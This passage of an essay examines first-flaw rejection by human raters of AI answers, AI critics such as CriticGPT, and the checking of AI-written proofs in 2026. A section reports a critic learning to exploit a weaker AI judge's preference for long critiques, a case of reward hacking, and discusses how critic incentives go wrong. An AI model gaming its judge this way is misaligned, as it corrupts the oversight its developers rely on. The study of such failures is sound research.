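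A reward model that used the reading records predicted a person's preference between two answers correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. But Chang and colleagues chose capable AI systems whose answers usually had no errors obvious to someone new to the topic, so people who stopped halfway were probably bored or satisfied, or had seen enough to choose.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a laboratory eye tracker, which is more precise than a webcam. Their 24 participants rated two responses to each prompt, one after the other, and then chose between them. They read preferred and non-preferred responses differently, but the difference could come from errors, style, relevance or anything else that makes one answer better.

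Two of these datasets also exclude some of the people who read least. De Langis and colleagues dropped trials in which someone had read under 10% of the words, and Chang and colleagues removed workers partly because they had looked at too little of the text. These exclusions were reasonable because such records often come from accidents or carelessness, but a rater who sees a fatal flaw in the opening line and moves on would produce the same kind of record. In the mouse-tracking study, the dropped trials were only 1.9% of the total, so excluding them can't have hidden a very common habit.

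Berbaum's two-version design would work for raters as well as referees. Researchers could show raters a long AI-written argument in the mouse-tracking interface, with or without an early fatal flaw, and have them click on each error as they noticed it. Researchers could then use the log to measure how much the raters read after the first click.

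## AI critics that hand the rater a flaw

An AI critic reads an answer and writes objections to it, usually quoting the passage each one concerns. If a critic writes that step 3 of the reservoir answer leaves out a paper mill, the rater doesn't have to think of the mill themselves and only has to check whether it exists and how much water it takes.

A rater who stops at the first apparent flaw will now stop at the critic's first objection, regardless of which part of the argument it concerns. The risk of rejecting a sound argument also depends more on the number of objections than on the argument's length. Suppose a rater treats 5% of false or trivial objections as fatal. The rater will then accept a sound argument 81% of the time after reading four such objections, but only 36% of the time after reading twenty.

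### Early critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's contractors a text and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some contractors also saw up to eight critiques by a language model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. Those contractors found about 50% more flaws without taking much longer.

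Contractors shown critiques might have been accepting bad objections, so the researchers also used deliberately misleading summaries, most of which contained one flaw that was hard to spot. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections made with critiques to be valid, and 73% of those made without, so the extra objections were about as good as the rest.

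Most of the extra flaws were minor, though. With the critic's help, contractors found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%, but their average rating fell only from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Someone who rejected every summary in which they found a flaw would have rejected far more of them because of the critic, even though the contractors thought the summaries only somewhat worse.

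OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing about at least one real bug made it easier for them to tell a good critique from one that merely sounded good. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

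CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A human rater had already caught each of those bugs, so they were probably easier to find than average.

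McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem in an answer, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look more effective than it should, because the 6% figure was not limited to answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

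In the other 76% of cases, the contractor did not think the critic had found anything that serious. A rater who rejected every answer CriticGPT objected to would have turned down about three acceptable answers for each seriously flawed one.

### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments were more likely to include a given bug, and also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks. They could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each piece of code, the software generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

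reward model's score + *b* × number of passages criticised

Raising *b* made the critiques more complete and less reliable. The researchers tried four settings, which gave between two and five comments on average. They don't know which is best for training an AI system, because finding out would have meant collecting data and training separately at each setting, which was too expensive.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented or trivial ones, though still more than people working without help. This improvement depends on the contractor checking every comment. Someone who rejects the code at the first plausible comment is exposed to the false alarms in CriticGPT's longer list and may never reach its best comment.

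Suppose a critic makes four comments in random order, one of them about a fatal flaw, and the rater finds each of the other three convincing half the time. A rater who stops at the first convincing comment reaches the fatal flaw with probability

(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) / 4

or about 47%. They are right to reject the answer, but more than half the time they give the wrong reason.

### FindTheFlaws and the critics of 2025 and 2026

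To find out whether a critic has identified the real flaw, researchers need arguments whose flaws they already know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five sets:

- **Adversarial MedQA:** 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians reviewed each of its answers, spending a median of 29 minutes on a question.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus:** 191 usable science questions, each with a correct solution and one designed to fool non-experts. Twenty scientists, 17 of them with doctorates, checked or rewrote the solutions.
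- **Modified TheoremQA:** 95 questions from mathematics, science, engineering and finance. GPT-4 put errors into expert solutions, and the researchers checked and revised the results.
- **Python650:** 648 programming problems, with arguments for and against a proposed program. Two programmers assessed each program and its arguments.
- **CELS:** 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Lawyers, doctors and experienced Lojban speakers marked the flawed sentences and explained what was wrong.

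In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues tested eight AI models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. They gave each model one score for telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning (an F1 score) and another for naming the same error as the experts. The table shows the best AI result for each set that has a human comparison on both tasks.

| Material | Flawed or sound: best AI | Flawed or sound: people | Right error named: best AI | Right error named: people |
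|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 94 | 55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 97 | 89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 90 | 91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 90 | 92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 94 | 94 | 82% | 85% |

The best AI models matched or beat the experts on most of this, although picking the best of eight for each figure favors AI. The medical comparison is with a single clinician, and the law set is small. Recchia and colleagues had no human scores for the science and theorem questions, so they gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked for the first error. Its answer matched the dataset's in 79% and 91% of cases, so some of the disagreement is probably about which error comes first.

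Another test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Experts identified the flaw in the argument in only 26% of cases, and the best AI model did so in 40%. Low agreement among the experts may partly explain these results. But a rater who checks a critic faces much the same task, and it is easy to miss that an objection is bad when the answer really is wrong.

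Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested somewhat newer critics on whole scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, but they did not compare final verdicts. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from AI reviewers, which could make at most five points per paper.

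| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best referee, but their correct points were more often important. This is a big change from the critics of 2022, which mainly found minor flaws, and the leading AI systems have improved again since these reviewers were tested. Even so, overreaction to minor issues was one of the three most common causes of the AI reviewers' incorrect points, along with ignorance of a subfield's conventions and losing track of material spread across long papers and their supplements.

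If each of GPT-5.2's criticisms independently has a 14% chance of being wrong, a review with four of them has a 45% chance of containing at least one mistake. Even a correct, significant objection is rarely fatal to a paper. Most of the 82 papers must have received at least one, yet all of them were eventually published. The study included only published papers, so it can't show how often such objections are fatal in general. An objection counted as significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, which describes a repairable flaw at least as well as a fatal one.

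### What happens to the flaws a critic misses

If an AI critic doesn't flag a step, raters may take that as approval. There is some evidence that people rely too much on AI help, though it comes from a study of a different kind of help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale.

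On questions the model got wrong on its own, the majority verdict of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On questions the model got right, people's accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, even though people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

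Asking several raters won't solve this if they all read the same critique. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves little, but if sharing a critique does make ratings more similar, agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they are right. Using several AI critics may not add much variety. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

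### When the critic wins if the rater rejects

A developer could train a critic by rewarding it whenever the rater rejects the answer. Suppose the reservoir answer has the "litres a week" typo and also leaves out the mill. The rater can confirm the typo at a glance and accepts that objection 95% of the time. Confirming the omission requires a call to the water company, and the rater accepts that objection 70% of the time. If the rater rejects the answer for either flaw, the critic is rewarded more often for pointing out the typo. It would be rewarded just as often if the typo were the only flaw.

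In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system at Google DeepMind with this kind of incentive. The system solved mathematics problems and critiqued its own solutions, and a weaker AI system acted as the judge. The critic received less reward the more often the judge accepted the solution. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques.

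Capping the critiques at 150 words fixed this. With the cap, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic, and the share of problems solved peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, training would probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. They also admit that the cap prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly.

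Criticism doesn't have to cause false rejections if the critic isn't rewarded for every rejection. Elasky and colleagues tested critics that hadn't been trained with such a reward, and these critics helped some judges reject more wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

### Ways to keep small objections from deciding the verdict

Putting the most serious objection first would help a rater who stops early. Saunders and colleagues sorted critiques by predicted helpfulness rather than seriousness. One of their published samples is a summary of why US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo wanted a narrower view of human rights. All five of the model's critiques of it are about the spelling of "principles", and a contractor marked three of them as helpful. Given these critiques, a rater who rejects at the first valid point would reject the summary over a spelling mistake.

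Saunders and colleagues had contractors assess eight critiques of each summary, then judged the summary by the most severe valid critique. This picked out better summaries than using only the critique that the model scored as most helpful. But no experiment here varied the order of the critiques to see whether raters' verdicts changed. Severity is also partly a matter of opinion. When two experts in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed only 60% of the time.

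Letting the author reply could expose an objection as false or trivial. In the reservoir example, the author could point out that the typo changes nothing. Most of the evidence on replies comes from AI judges. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges they tested, but Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of argument compensated for a weaker judge. People have conceded and contested objections in debate experiments, but none of those experiments isolated the effect of replying to a critic.

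Another option is to penalise objections that fail on inspection. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for an objection that stands and loses *L* points for one that fails. If the objection has probability *p* of standing, the critic should raise it only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 4 points for a wrong objection, a critic needs to be more than 80% sure of an objection before raising it. That would discourage invented bugs but not the typo, which is certain to stand. A critic that is only 50% sure about the paper mill would leave it out, although it is the objection most worth checking. The penalty therefore has to depend on severity too, or the critic needs a way to raise a doubt without asserting it.

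The contractors who rated critiques for CriticGPT were told to favour accurate, concise ones without nitpicks. Training on those ratings led CriticGPT to report fewer invented and trivial bugs than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues say it still reported them at quite a high rate.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses an automatic filter instead. An AI system revises its answer in response to a critique, and the critique is kept for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The correctness check can't screen out trivial objections to an answer that was already right, because fixing a typo leaves it right, so the relevance and usefulness check has to catch them. The filter works only for questions with a known correct answer.

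The most direct remedy is to ask the rater whether the conclusion still holds despite the objection, as it does with the typo but not with the mill. Rewarding the critic only when the conclusion fails gives it an incentive to look for the mill. Saunders and colleagues tested nearly the opposite rule, which counts an answer as bad if there is a helpful critique of it. They used the AI model's scores instead of human verdicts to try to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The rule did worse than asking the model directly whether a summary had flaws, and the researchers suspect that nitpicks were part of the reason.

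Asking only about the conclusion isn't enough. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, yet the critic still won almost every time until the researchers limited its words. None of these studies asked people to say, for each objection, whether the conclusion still stood. Among the experiments with people, the recheck of "flawless" answers came closest, because contractors decided how much each critique should change the rating of the whole answer. They left most of those ratings roughly unchanged, which a rater who rejects an answer at the first flaw would not have done.

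## Checking AI-written mathematics in 2026

Every step of a mathematical proof usually has to be right for the proof to hold, so stopping at the first error should work better on proofs than on most other writing. In 2026 AI systems wrote hundreds of research-level proofs, and people and computers checked many of them. In February most of the proofs that experts checked were wrong. By autumn most of the recorded errors were repairable, and some of the objections were mistaken.

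### How mathematicians read proofs

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged whether short proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, presumably to work out why one followed from the other. The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

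People read published proofs differently. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians and identified three strategies: reading line by line, splitting the proof into modules, and relying on the authority of others who had read it. In a later survey, 118 mathematicians said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them, and that they considered the reputations of the author and the journal.

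In their eye-tracking study, Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians' first pass through a proof took about half of the total reading time on average. They took this as evidence that experts don't skim first and read closely afterwards. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the data and concluded that the mathematicians had often skimmed first. If readers reject a proof at the first error they find, skimming can affect which error that is. A reader who skims for the main idea may notice a strategy that can't work before a misprint in line 3, while a line-by-line reader finds the misprint first.

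In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) reports being more suspicious of an AI argument than of one from a colleague whose work is familiar, because an AI system can surround a single mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics. Idrissi usually asks two or three other AI models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically. If the models find nothing, Idrissi doesn't count that as independent confirmation, because the models' errors are related.

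Human proofs also contain plenty of errors. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Math Reviews*, and judged that Bergman had found an error in 17 of the papers, or a third. Lamport counted any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author believed to be correct, so his count doesn't show how many of the 17 papers had a fatal flaw. The cryptographer Bernstein includes Lamport's account in a list of flawed proofs.

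### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Each problem was a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one. The mathematicians kept their own solutions encrypted until 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the AI systems the organisers tested produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. One of those two problems already had a nearly identical proof in the literature. A sketch of the proof for another problem was available online, but the systems failed to fill in its gaps.

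Confidence was therefore useless as a guide, and someone who rejected all ten proofs unread would have been right about eight.

OpenAI posted its own attempts on 14 February, using an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. Six days later, OpenAI put the number at five or more in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had come to believe that its proof for problem 2 was incorrect after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought its proofs for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct, and several others were under review.

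Before posting the proofs, OpenAI's staff had the model go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify them, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. They still posted a wrong proof of problem 2. They also asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them. Asking for an expansion is a useful alternative to rejecting a proof at the first unclear step, because the expansion either supplies the missing reason or makes the gap easier to see.

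### An objection to a formula that was not in the paper

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote formal versions for Lean to check.

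Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. An early audit of the sixth result had reported one, but it was a false alarm. The assessments vary in depth, and the review is not independent because the Sienickis contributed to some of them.

The result concerns games that two players play *n* times in parallel. Let *D* be a set of these games, *W_D* the event that the players win all the games in *D*, and *W̄ᵢ* the event that they lose game *i*. The manuscript's condition is

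(1 / (*n* − |*D*|)) × Σ P(*W̄ᵢ* | *W_D*) > δ

where the sum runs over the games outside *D*. In words, if the players have won every game in *D*, their average chance of losing one of the others is more than δ. At least one of those games must then have a chance of loss above δ. Adding it to *D* multiplies the probability of winning every game in *D* by less than 1 − δ.

The software that extracted the PDF's text had dropped the bar over *W*. The condition then required the players' average chance of *winning* to be above δ, which doesn't give the same reduction. The auditors' objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but that wasn't the formula in the manuscript. The Sienickis withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

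This error is particularly awkward for a policy of stopping early, because a reader who rejected the proof at that line would have had a specific objection and a plausible counterexample. A second reader of the same extracted text would not have helped, because the bar was missing from that text.

Sometimes the author can show that a suspected error isn't one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that in November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought he had found a flaw in an argument that Wouter van Doorn had worked out without AI and posted online. After a quick exchange of comments, van Doorn convinced Tao that the argument was correct.

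How seriously to take an objection also depends on how often the proofs are wrong. Suppose an expert raises a serious objection to 80% of wrong proofs and 20% of right ones. If 80% of the proofs are wrong, as in the First Proof organisers' tests, then 94% of the proofs that draw an objection are wrong. If only 5% of the proofs are wrong, then 17% of those that draw an objection are wrong. A reader who learned in February to trust every serious-looking objection would therefore wrongly reject many proofs from a better system, even if the objections were as good as before.

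Sienicki and Sienicki avoid a simple choice between accepting and rejecting by allowing four findings about a problem:

- a confirmed error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference;
- an unresolved gap, where the manuscript doesn't justify a necessary step well enough;
- an omission in the exposition, which a reader can fill in without changing the claim;
- incomplete verification, where the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to decide.

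They use the last one for the eighth result. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones because several analytic passages were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error. Someone who treated the second review as a rejection would have mistaken passages the reviewer couldn't check for passages that were wrong.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger batch of mathematics. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

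*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarizes the results four days after the release. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, or about 156 of the 372. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal for frontier mathematics.

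A single sign error caused all three withdrawals. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. First-error rejection would have been correct for all three, and a reader who stopped at the sign error in the first would also have had good reason to doubt the other two.

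Someone who rejected every manuscript with a known error would have rejected 17 manuscripts and been wrong about 14 of them, since those 14 were repaired. The errors still undiscovered may not follow this pattern. Four days was enough to find a wrong sign or a missing condition, but probably not for an expert to work through most of the longer proofs. Serious errors that take weeks to find could only appear in later counts.

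The manuscripts also depend on one another. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions uses new results from two other manuscripts in the release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole proof would have an 86% chance. A reader who found nothing wrong in the 62 pages would still need to check the other two manuscripts or have some other reason to trust them.

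*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a smaller collaboration, in which researchers assembled a set of open problems that they expected to be too hard for publicly available AI models. OpenAI returned proposed solutions to 21 of them, and the researchers judged ten to be genuine. They described the AI-written material as poorly written and said that understanding and rewriting it took substantial work. They also had to put effort into about one bad solution for every good one.

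### Why an error in a proof does not refute its theorem

A proof shows that a theorem follows from facts that mathematicians already accept. If one step fails, the proof no longer shows this, but the theorem may still be true. A counterexample is much more damaging because it shows that the theorem as stated is false, so every proof of it contains an error, even if no one has found it.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems, including the unit distance problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. A reader who rejected each paper at its first error would have rejected all eleven and been wrong about the main conclusion each time.

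Errors in human papers can be just as easy to repair. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents and Lean to check statistics papers. In one paper, the system found that a corollary's proof relied on a condition about points whose distances from the origin differ by a factor of two. The corollary covers every value of a parameter β above 2, but the condition holds only when β is at least 1 + log₂ 3, or about 2.585. Changing the factor from two to three makes the condition hold for every β above 2, so the corollary is still true.

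A theorem may not need to change even if the error in its proof is more serious than a wrong constant. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to check an algebra paper he had published with a former student in 2023. ChatGPT found that some of the transformations used in one proof were described incorrectly, but noted that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. His co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier. Some of the other mistakes that Castillo-Ramirez confirmed in published papers were theorems with counterexamples, so he could not have treated every flag as a problem of wording.

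Whether an error can be repaired depends on what else uses the faulty step. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) therefore lists the results that depend on each flawed item, and argues that this list is more informative than the number of flaws. In the proof it examines, a misplaced value affects one inequality directly and is also used in later error bounds. Anyone who corrects the value must also recompute those bounds and check that the conclusion still follows.

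A theorem can also have support from outside its original proof. One of OpenAI's August results disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Sienicki and Sienicki report that another mathematician, with help from AI, independently found a different counterexample, so the conjecture would still be false even if OpenAI's argument contained an error. OpenAI also proved a stronger statement, with infinitely many examples instead of a single pair, but the independent work doesn't support that part. In the terms used for everyday arguments, each proof is conjunctive, but two independent proofs make the case for their shared conclusion cumulative.

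A proof can still be wrong after its first error is repaired. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer presented in 2022. GPT-6 Pro wrote the proof, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. The second error may have been there from the start, or the repair may have introduced it. Either way, the author needed a fresh check of the whole argument after the repair.

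### How often an error is a serious one

Estimating how many false rejections a strict reader would make requires knowing how serious the errors in ordinary papers are. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues used the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol to collect data on this. Gehrunger explains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that the model extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, and searched for explicit counterexamples. The team then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

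A "literal gap" means that the author's intention is clear but the theorem is false as written. For example, three statements in the statistics paper with the faulty factor of two left out the condition that a random variable is positive, so they failed for a variable that always equals zero. A minor error needs a simple repair, and a major one requires the author to rework a central claim.

| | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
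|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 656 | 137 |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Papers rejected if any error counts | 422 (64%) | 54 (39%) |
| Rejected papers with a major error | 39 of 422 (9%) | 2 of 54 (4%) |

A reader who rejected every paper with any error would have rejected 64% of the earlier papers, and only 9% of those had a major error. For every rejected paper with a major error, the reader would have rejected nearly ten with only lesser errors in the earlier group and 26 in the later group. Ignoring literal gaps would help, but not enough. The reader would still have rejected 239 of the earlier papers and 24 of the later ones, and only 16% and 8% of those, respectively, had a major error.

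The later papers contained fewer errors of every kind. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. If so, the papers really are better. Another possible reason is that more of the papers were partly AI-written, and an AI model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. More than a quarter of the arXiv papers from those months acknowledged using AI. If this second explanation is right, some errors in the later papers went undetected. Because only two major errors were found, the true rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

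Looking for counterexamples makes it easier to confirm an error, but it misses every flawed proof of a true theorem. This study could have found no errors in any of the eleven OpenAI preprints whose conclusions survived. Counting flawed proofs of true theorems would increase the share of papers that a strict reader rejects. It could also increase the share with a fatal flaw, because a flaw in the proof of a true theorem can still be hard to repair. So the 9% figure could be too high or too low for someone who reads proofs line by line.

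An AI checker will also flag things that are not errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 on published papers about AI. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the issues it found were minor. When Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers, it flagged mistakes in five, and the mistakes were real in all five, though this is a very small sample.

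A mathematician can usually check one of these flags much faster than the whole paper. Castillo-Ramirez can verify a claim that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 in a few minutes if someone shows him why, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine the concrete objections. He also warns that a paper with no flags isn't necessarily correct.

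### What a Lean check settles

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. This removes most of the problems human readers have when checking steps, such as getting tired near the end, skimming familiar passages or trusting a well-known author. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in Lean's formal language is proved.

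People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted, and Lean's conventions make this harder. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's library defines division by zero to give zero. In Lean, *x* = 0 therefore satisfies 1/*x* = 0, an equation with no solution in ordinary mathematics. Someone who formalised a claim about 1/*x* and forgot to exclude zero could get a valid proof of the wrong claim.

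Even careful people make mistakes of this kind. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals, reviewed the results by hand, and then ran several audits with AI models. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. Another seven statements were faithful to the original paper, but that paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. No one has found another faulty statement since the researchers corrected these and released the collection. A larger collection of conjectures, with 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

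Valid proofs can fall short of a claim even when their statements are correct. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines a contribution to the Prove2Me platform that included 21 auxiliary theorems, all accepted by Lean's kernel. None of them was a step toward the contribution's main target, which remained unproved. A reader who judged the contribution by its number of accepted theorems would have overrated it.

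Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the statement that Lean checked, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the author claims. Lean verifies only the statement it was given. Someone has to compare that statement with the manuscript's theorem, and judging the claimed achievement requires knowledge of the earlier literature. For example, the theorem may be correct but already known, or it may cover fewer cases than the announcement suggests.

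According to Leech and colleagues, no one had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking this should be quick for some results. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which controls how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's library, so there is little room for a mistake. A theorem about objects that the library doesn't yet contain needs new definitions, and a reader has to check those too.

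A Lean proof therefore changes where a human reader should start. In the reservoir example, it was best to begin with the check most likely to expose a fatal flaw per minute spent. For the zeta result, that means reading the nine-line formal statement before the 199-page manuscript. If the statement is right, an error on page 80 is a fault in the explanation and no reason to doubt the theorem. The manuscript is still worth correcting, because people will want to learn from the argument.

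About 216 of the 372 problems had no complete Lean proof on 10 October. For those, judging whether the theorem was proved still depended on people and AI systems reading the manuscript.

### Limited human attention

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, finding simpler versions and using the result elsewhere. Mathematicians' limited attention restricts how many theorems go through this process. The three cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored. They doubted that formal proofs about computer programs would ever go through the process, because they were too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

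The argument applies at least as well to AI-written mathematics. An expert who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need almost 28 years to read the October release. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that people were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

Supporters of formal proof can answer that the kernel now does the tedious checking, so people need to read only the statement and its definitions. This is a strong reply when the question is whether a theorem is true. But people must still read those parts carefully, as the 11 faulty statements from the *Annals* show, and the kernel's check doesn't help them understand why the theorem is true.

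Some mathematicians think understanding is the main point. Idrissi would consider a question unfinished if an AI system settled it with a proof that didn't explain the answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 problems could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, objecting that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson rejects that complaint but wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results.

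The social process also seems to still work for results that people care about. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how, within weeks of the August release, mathematicians had used the method behind one of the ten proofs to construct new examples. Another researcher had strengthened OpenAI's bounds on how hard certain lattice problems are to solve approximately. If the stronger theorem is right and uses the same definitions, the weaker one follows from it. Xie is looking for reusable ideas in the October release before checking whether each proof is valid, starting with 38 of the 372 families. If one of those manuscripts contained an error, readers would still need to check whether it affected the idea, since a technique can be useful even if the proof that introduced it fails.

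## Rejecting a paper for one invented reference

Deleting an invented reference from a mathematics paper usually leaves the proof unchanged. Such a reference is easier to fix than almost any error in the proofs, most of which were also repairable. Yet in 2025 and 2026 several scientific venues decided that one invented reference was enough to reject a paper, and arXiv began suspending authors for a year.

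An invented reference cites a work that doesn't exist. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a language model may invent a paper or corrupt the details of a real one. Of 100 such references in papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on AI, 66 were entirely made up. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, counts a garbled reference as invented only if an average reader couldn't work out in a reasonable time which paper the author meant.

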